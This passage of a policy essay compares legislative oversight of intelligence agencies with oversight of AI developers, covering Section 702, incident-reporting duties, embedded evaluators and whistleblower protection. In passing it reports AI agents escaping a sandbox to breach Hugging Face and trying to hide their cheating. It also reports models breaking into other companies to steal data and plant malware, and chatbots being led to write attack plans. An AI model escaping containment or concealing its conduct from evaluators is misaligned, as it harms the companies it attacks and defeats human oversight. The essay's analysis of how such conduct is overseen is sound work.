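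In November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, pushed to renew Section 702 before the new Congress met. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden as saying that he had never felt so close to real reform. Section 702 was still expired in late November, and Warner thought it could be revived in 2026 only as part of a larger bill, which would probably deny members a separate vote on warrants.

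The sunset clause let Democrats retaliate against an appointment that the Senate had no vote on. Trump named Clayton as his permanent choice on the day of the House defeat, so the pressure may have shortened Pulte's tenure. It has not yet led to any new protection for Americans' messages. Congress had weakened its own deadline by letting court approvals outlast the law, so the agencies will not face a serious risk of losing the program before March.

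### Zegart's explanation of weak oversight

In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, puts much of the blame for poor oversight of intelligence on Congress. Members of Congress often blame secretive officials, and Zegart accepts that secrecy is a problem. She argues that members also win few votes through oversight, have little chance to become good at it, and do not fully control the agencies' money. She interviewed more than 80 intelligence officials, legislators and staff, and almost all of them thought that oversight was bad and getting worse.

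Overseeing intelligence agencies wins legislators few votes because they cannot discuss most of the work, and because no congressional district depends on intelligence the way Iowa depends on farming. There are also few outside groups that might reward a diligent member. Of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 4% dealt with foreign policy of any kind. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Zegart that nobody "ever gets a bridge built" by serving on an intelligence committee. The share of the Senate intelligence committee's members who also held top leadership posts in the chamber fell from 73% in 1987 to 33% in 2007.

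New members also start out knowing very little about intelligence. Only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had worked for an intelligence agency, whereas at least a third of the Armed Services committees' members have typically served in the military. Bob Graham, who once chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, estimated that learning the basics took half of a member's eight-year term on the committee. The Senate had abolished its term limit by 2005, but the House still limited members' time on its intelligence committee in 2022.

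| Measure | Intelligence committee | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005 | 23 | 77 for Energy and Commerce, 104 for Foreign Affairs |
| Bills the Senate committee considered per year, 1985–2005 | 6 | 118 for Foreign Relations, 241 for Commerce |
| Senate committee members who served ten years or more, 1975–2008 | 15% | 30% for Armed Services, 31% for Banking |
| House committee members who served ten years or more | 5% | 32% for Armed Services, 23% for Banking |
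| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | Down 15% | Up 59% for Armed Services |

Agencies can exploit the split between the committees that authorize their work and those that fund it. In 2004 Rockefeller revealed on the Senate floor that the Intelligence Committee had twice voted to cancel a secret satellite program, but appropriators had kept it going. According to the *New York Times*, the program's cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, and the satellites could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather. In an ordinary policy area, interest groups and reporters would notice an agency bypassing a committee, but almost nobody could do so here because the program was secret.

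The appropriators have little time to examine what they fund. The Senate's defense subcommittee was responsible for about $33.5 billion of spending per member in fiscal 2010, and intelligence made up less than a tenth of the defense budget. Senator Kit Bond told Zegart that the subcommittee usually got through the whole intelligence bill in about 20 minutes. The commission that investigated the 11 September attacks had recommended giving the intelligence committees control of intelligence spending too. The Senate rejected the idea by 73 to 24, and all but one member of the Appropriations Committee opposed it.

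Zegart is less convincing on term limits. She suggests that legislators like the limits because they can leave quickly for committees that do more for their constituents. But members who want to leave can usually ask for another assignment even without term limits, and the Senate gave up its limits when reformers asked. She also gives too little credit to the official reason, that long-serving members might become too friendly with the agencies. The subcommittees that failed to notice the abuses of the 1950s and 1960s had a reputation for being too friendly with them.

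### The case that the committees work better than they look

Some of Zegart's comparisons are also unfair to the committees. A commerce committee handles bills on dozens of industries, while an intelligence committee puts most of its legislation into one large bill a year, so comparing six bills with 241 is a poor way to judge effort. Counting hearings is better, but as Zegart acknowledges, it misses phone calls, staff visits and the plans officials drop to avoid a hearing.

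The committees receive a lot of material. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published an assessment that "there is no dearth of oversight", with hundreds of reports, briefings, calls and hearings a year. In this view, legislators ask for more and more detail because they distrust the agencies, but still don't learn whether a program is succeeding. That is compatible with Zegart's account, since members with more expertise would probably ask better questions. One committee employee told her that fewer than half of members came in to read the classified material they already had.

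Defenders also see advantages in dividing the work among several committees. More legislators learn about secret programs, and the House and Senate can check each other's conclusions. Congress once concentrated nuclear oversight in one committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members became experts and had great influence over nuclear policy. It abolished the committee in 1977, partly because the members were both shaping the policy and supervising the agency that carried it out.

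Congress has fixed some of the weaknesses Zegart identified. Since 2004, each senator on the Intelligence Committee has been allowed a dedicated staff member, and staff from the intelligence and appropriations committees can attend each other's hearings. Some of her evidence on satellites is also encouraging. A Senate employee told her in 2009 that the committee had objected to three programs in five years and that two of them had ended, though they had lasted "longer than they should have".

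Himes calls Section 702 the country's "most rigorously overseen" intelligence program. He may be right, because a court, inspectors general and several committees all examine it. But the court was still finding serious problems with searches in 2026, 18 years after Congress created the program. This does not prove him wrong, since good oversight would also find problems. His claim would be easier to judge if the government published the court's ruling.

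Outsiders mostly see the failures, because a committee that quietly talks an agency out of a bad plan can't publicize it. Even so, one scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service finds that across four decades, members have monitored agencies without much energy until a scandal or disaster, investigated hard for a while, and then lost interest. The phone records program fits this pattern well, but the interrogation inquiry fits it only partly, because the committee kept going for years after press coverage faded.

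### Britain's different design

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, none of them ministers. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they choose their own chair. They can require the agencies to supply information, but a minister can withhold it, and the committee mostly examines operations that have already ended. It does not control the agencies' budgets. The Prime Minister sees its reports first and can remove sensitive passages or delay publication. Boris Johnson received its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. The committee also cut short an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because Theresa May's government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from.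 Its 2018 report still identified 232 cases in which British personnel continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew of or suspected mistreatment. The committee can uncover wrongdoing, but it depends more on the government's cooperation than its American counterparts do.

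## Where the comparison with intelligence agencies holds and where it fails

Members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee learn what ministers allow the agencies to tell them. Legislators who question an AI developer are in a similar position, because the company holds most of the evidence. People also compare AI developers with intelligence agencies because both do secret, highly technical work that can affect national security. Jay Rockefeller complained in a 2003 letter about wiretapping that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and many members of Congress could have written the same about OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach.

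Some people conclude from the comparison that legislators should oversee AI developers with the tools they use on intelligence agencies, such as reporting duties and closed briefings. Others conclude that the intelligence agencies themselves should examine AI models. Someone can accept one idea and reject the other, and much of the published criticism is about the agencies' role.

### Who makes the comparison, and who objects

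In War on the Rocks (2025), a national security website, a writer who had often criticized excessive government secrecy argued that governments should treat the leading AI laboratories as "strategic national assets" instead of commercial technology companies. The writer doubted that openness alone could manage systems that may one day exceed human intelligence.

The intelligence committees have started to take an interest in the companies. On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). A week later Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, was due to meet Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, though his spokesperson would not say what was on the agenda (Stanciuc,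 *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, 2026). Jim Himes, Warner's counterpart in the House, had said in May that it would be "insane" for spy agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking, but he wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026).

The law professor Ashley Deeks applies the comparison to the government's own use of AI. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that classification already hides national security decisions from the public, and that AI can hide the reasons for a decision even from the officials who make it. Deeks suggests, among other things, a law on high-risk national security AI modeled on the covert action statute. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, similarly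 proposes that Congress approve advanced AI before the executive branch uses it in the functions most open to abuse. Both proposals concern agencies that Congress created and funds, so they avoid most of the problems that arise with a private company.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that a review staffed by intelligence officials and influenced by the industry would be no better than trusting a few chief executives. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, worries that testing is moving from civilian bodies to national security agencies that also buy AI, which could blur the line between regulator and customer. Ball now works for OpenAI (24/7 Wall St., *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*, 2026), so he has an interest in who tests its models. But the Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives his worry some support, because the Pentagon was a customer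 pressing for fewer restrictions.

### One break-in under two sets of rules

Suppose the NSA was testing a program that could attack computers by itself, and the program escaped and broke into an American company's network.

The National Security Act would require that both intelligence committees be told promptly of any illegal intelligence activity and the steps taken to correct it. Even if the agency argued that an accident was not a crime, it would still have to report a significant failure. It would also have to tell the attorney general if an employee might have broken criminal law, and tell the president's Intelligence Oversight Board about unlawful activity. The agency's inspector general could investigate without being asked. If the inspector general reported a particularly serious problem, the agency's head would have seven days to send that report to Congress.

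No general law would require the agency to disclose its attack to the company. The agency would probably classify the incident, and the company might spend months looking for a foreign hacker.

OpenAI had no duty to tell Congress about the July breach. In California, Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the state's emergency services office, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) called it "far from clear" whether the breach was reportable under the California, New York and Illinois laws. Snow spoke before METR published its finding that the agents had tried to hide their cheating, and deception is one of the grounds for a report. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of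 the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, but it defines those incidents mostly by grave harm, so the requirement may not have applied either.

OpenAI's legal position toward its victim was also uncertain. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a hacked company has the same duties to notify others whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent, but it is less clear who is responsible for what the agent did. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. Computer crime laws generally depend on what the accused intended, which is hard to establish when hundreds of agents planned the attack.

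| Who might expect to hear | From the NSA | From OpenAI in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Both intelligence committees, promptly | No duty |
| Law enforcement | The attorney general, if an employee may have committed a crime | No general duty; Hugging Face reported the attack |
| State government | No duty | California, if the breach met SB 53's definition |
| The victim | No general duty | No clear duty; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July |
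| The public | No duty, and probably a ban on telling | No duty; OpenAI announced it on 21 July |

OpenAI had to report very little about the incident but disclosed it publicly. It may have had little choice, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The NSA would have had to report much more, but only to a few dozen legislators, who could not have discussed it publicly.

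Neither an intelligence agency nor an AI developer can report an incident it hasn't noticed. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, report that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Nobody had noticed at the time, so a duty to report incidents would not have helped. A law would also have to make developers keep records of what their agents do and search them for signs of trouble.

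### Where legislators are weaker against a company

An AI developer has no duty to inform Congress, no budget that Congress can cut, and no director for the Senate to confirm. At Jay Clayton's confirmation hearing in July, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand urged him to restore three intelligence centers that the administration had merged into other offices. According to MeriTalk's *Clayton Says ODNI Should Act as ‘Board of Directors’ Over Intel Community*, Clayton would commit only to an assessment. That was a modest promise, but he made it in public and needed the senators' votes. Altman didn't need votes from Josh Hawley's subcommittee, and he declined its invitation.

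A company also has constitutional rights that an agency lacks. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually let legislators require businesses to disclose plain facts, but they are more suspicious of laws that require opinions. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. An AI developer might challenge a duty to publish its views on how dangerous its models are on the same grounds. A duty to report a break-in would be easier to defend in court, because whether a break-in happened is a question of fact.

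Congress can reorganize or abolish an agency by name, but a law that names a company can be challenged as a bill of attainder. The Constitution forbids such bills, which punish a particular person or group without a trial, and lower courts have considered claims by companies. In practice the rule leaves Congress a lot of room. In 2018, a federal appeals court upheld a law that banned the Russian company Kaspersky's software from government computers, because the law's purpose was to protect the computers, not to punish the company. The same court later rejected TikTok's claim that a law naming it was a bill of attainder. Legislators can reduce the legal risk further by setting thresholds, as the FRONTIER Act does, instead of naming OpenAI or Anthropic.

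The political difference probably matters more than the constitutional one. A 1919 law bars federal agencies from spending public money on campaigns to get citizens to pressure Congress, although officials may still argue their case to legislators directly. The Hatch Act prohibits CIA and NSA employees from campaigning for a party or candidate even in their free time. AI companies face no such limits. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law on 2 June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI's president was also a major donor to a super PAC that targeted Alex Bores, an author of New York's AI safety law.

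Intelligence agencies have political influence too. Their contractors can lobby for programs the agencies want, and officials decide which successes to declassify. During the dispute over Section 702, the government publicized its high compliance rates while withholding a critical court ruling. But an AI company's executives can pay for advertisements to defeat a senator who scrutinizes the company, which an agency cannot do.

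A legislature may also find it harder to identify who is responsible. The CIA has one director, who answers for the whole agency. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that control of frontier AI is spread across models, computing power, applications and their users, in several countries. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run and change it on their own machines. Inspectors in the developer's offices could not see what those people do.

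### Where legislators are stronger

A president can claim executive privilege to withhold information from Congress, which no company can do. The privilege protects confidential communications about presidential decisions and some deliberations within agencies. In 2011 a House committee subpoenaed the Justice Department for records about Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents had let suspected smugglers buy guns. President Obama claimed privilege the next year, the House held the attorney general in contempt, and the resulting lawsuit did not end until 2019. By contrast, the Senate's suit against the head of the company Backpage took about five months to produce a court order.

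A company can cite its trade secrets when negotiating with a committee over what to disclose, but they don't give it a right to refuse. *Democrats Win Big* (2026), an article by the law firm Wiley in The Legal 500, predicts that the new committees will go to companies for information partly because companies have fewer defenses than the administration. But private witnesses gained some protection in July 2026, when a federal appeals court upheld the contempt conviction of Peter Navarro, a White House adviser. The court said that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep their common-law privileges, including attorney-client privilege. Congress will probably contest this.

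Companies also cannot classify their own records. Ron Wyden knew in 2013 that James Clapper's answer about phone records was false, but could not say so without revealing classified information. If an AI executive gave a false answer to a committee that had the company's documents, a senator could read those documents aloud in the chamber, and the Constitution would protect the senator from a lawsuit. The company might have a good reason for secrecy, for example if the documents explained how to steal a model, but the legislature would decide whether to publish them.

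Congress's auditors can investigate AI products much more freely than they can investigate intelligence agencies. The Government Accountability Office spent years arguing about its access to those agencies. In November 2026 it reported that its investigators, pretending to be planning attacks, had gotten four leading chatbots to write usable plans for setting off a bomb and disabling the electricity grid. Each plan took under 12 hours (Kornbluh, 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). The investigators did not need a security clearance or the developers' help. But such tests work only on models the public can use, and OpenAI was using the model most involved in the July attack only internally.

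Many people outside Congress can also act against a company more easily than against an intelligence agency. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it and could sue. By contrast, in 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the people who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. The program's secrecy made that almost impossible. New York City got sworn testimony from five AI developers, but it could not have forced the CIA to testify, because federal agencies are immune from local subpoenas. British MPs have questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but they could not make the head of an American intelligence agency attend.

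Selling shares to the public gives a company another reason to be candid, because investors can sue if it hides a serious risk. Kornbluh reports that Anthropic's filing for its share sale warned that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". An intelligence agency would probably not publish such a warning. But the warning did not discourage many buyers, and securities law does not require a company to reduce the dangers it discloses.

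AI company staff can also speak more freely than intelligence officers. An intelligence officer who reveals classified information can go to prison, and former officers must submit their writing for review for the rest of their lives. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in public posts. AI companies can still sue former employees who break confidentiality agreements, and current employees can lose their jobs, so legal protection for both groups is important.

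### Inspectors general and embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators who work inside the company are the closest thing an AI developer has to an inspector general. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The next month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and two organizations that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire.

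| | Agency inspector general | METR staff at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Law | The company's consent | Agreements with the company |
| Access | The agency's records and staff | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Who sees the findings | The agency's head and Congress | The public | The public |
| Limits on reporting | Classification | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
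| Who could end it | The president can fire the inspector general | No law requires Anthropic to continue | No law requires OpenAI to continue |

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot send them away or refuse them records. But bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential, while METR can publish. Legislators may therefore learn more about Anthropic's safety practices from METR than they could about a bank from its examiner.

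These arrangements clearly improve on what happened in July. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the breach as limited to seven questions agreed in advance with OpenAI, which could redact anything not already public. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that such contracts generally let developers influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. It recommends standard terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs. Several of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could benefit from a larger market for audits, but these recommendations would also restrict auditors.

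The value of inside access depends on what an evaluator is looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out three auditing tasks, and varied each network's size, how much of a model's internal activity it could see and how many questions it could ask. Seeing inside the model was decisive for catching a developer that passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another, but extra questions and computing power helped more in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Two of the three tasks used small models built for the experiment, so the results may not apply to the largest models. But they suggest that a few embedded evaluators and many outside testers would find different problems.

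The experiment dealt only with models, while an inspector general also investigates people. Hawley wanted to know when OpenAI's managers had learned of the agents' behaviour. The evidence was in messages and meeting notes, which an embedded evaluator could read only with the company's agreement. The CIA's director can stop an inspector general's investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must tell the intelligence committees why within seven days. OpenAI has no similar duty to explain a redaction to a legislature.

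METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) shows the value and the limits of publishing under such terms. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also disclosed that examples withheld from the public, which readers therefore could not check, had made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

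Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants the government to require embedded reviewers instead of leaving the choice to the companies. Under such a requirement, a company could no longer remove a reviewer whose findings it disliked. The law would also need to settle who pays the reviewers and whether Congress gets unredacted copies of their reports.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

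An intelligence employee with an urgent concern can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In the Ukraine case of 2019, the complaint was not sent on within the seven days, but the committees still learned that it existed because the inspector general had a separate legal duty to inform Congress. The law also protects employees from retaliation, though they mostly have to rely on the executive branch to enforce it.

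The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that California's SB 53 protects only certain employees of frontier developers, mainly those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The law covers reports about serious dangers to a manager with the power to act, the state attorney general or a federal authority. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would apply nationwide, and the Institute for Law & AI judged that it met almost all of the institute's recommendations.

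A dispute at OpenAI showed how much these details could matter. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three denied this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that the company had objected to how he did it. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

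Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety researchers. But OpenAI was investigating a dispute about its own conduct. An inspector general at an intelligence agency could have examined the files and reported to Congress, whereas the OpenAI researchers would have to sue or persuade a public official to take up the case.

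California's law might not help them even if Korbak's account is correct, because METR is a private organization and is not on the law's list of protected recipients. This gap matters because companies are inviting evaluators like METR into their offices, and the evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. The three researchers warned in a letter that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Legislators could close the gap by adding approved evaluators to the list, while still letting companies set reasonable rules for handling the most dangerous details, such as instructions for getting past a safeguard.

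### If intelligence officials take charge of AI

In 2026 the Trump administration gave intelligence officials a larger part in AI policy, which made the comparison more than an analogy. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, companies can voluntarily let the government examine new models for 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models qualify (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The NSA's director makes the final decision on each model, according to Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026).

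On 4 October Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new AI task force. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) points out that this gives an intelligence chief a leading role in domestic technology and economic policy. The task force coordinates the government's work on AI and does not regulate companies. Clayton had already called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause in developing it, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

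There are reasonable arguments for involving these officials. The NSA employs many people who understand hacking, while the civilian testing center, CAISI, has struggled to hire. Hickok opposes the NSA's role but accepts that publishing the test could show foreign governments which attacks the United States can detect. Congress can also question Clayton, who holds a Senate-confirmed office and regularly has to appear before the intelligence committees. Trump's previous AI adviser, David Sacks, held a White House post that did not need confirmation, and presidents often refuse to let such advisers testify.

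The agencies would also have a duty to keep those committees informed, but that duty covers "intelligence activities", and testing an American company's product may not count. Hickok notes that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office no role, and leaves the public unable to get the results through freedom of information requests. Legislators might therefore get more information than they now get from companies, but mostly through committees that meet in private and cannot disclose what they learn.

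If this system had covered the July breach and OpenAI had reported it to Clayton's office, the intelligence committees might have received a classified briefing within days. Greg Casar and Hawley, who did not sit on those committees, might not have heard about the breach, and neither might the state legislators who were deciding whether to strengthen their laws. Classification would not have stopped OpenAI from publishing its own records, since a company's information does not become a government secret just because officials receive a copy. But OpenAI could have told critics that it had already informed the proper authorities, and the public pressure that followed its disclosures might never have developed.

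Closer ties to the White House could also help companies withhold information from Congress. In August 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that executive privilege can protect confidential conversations between the president, or certain advisers, and people outside the government. Only the president can claim the privilege, but he might have his own reasons to keep a company's communications secret. A committee that asked OpenAI for its emails with the White House about a model could therefore end up in a long dispute with the president.

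Arnold and Llerena prefer to use the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, as a model. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes their proposal for a body that could compel documents and testimony about serious AI incidents and bring in outside experts such as METR. It would investigate only after clear triggers, and the law could protect some confidential information. The transportation board publishes its findings, so legislators and voters can use them. But it mostly investigates after an accident and cannot order anyone to follow its advice. An AI version would still need a regulator to act on its findings, and would probably have to share some evidence about cyberattacks privately with the NSA.

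Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's role in managing them, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, four weeks after Democrats take over the congressional committees. The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so the new committee chairs may have to request the report from Clayton.
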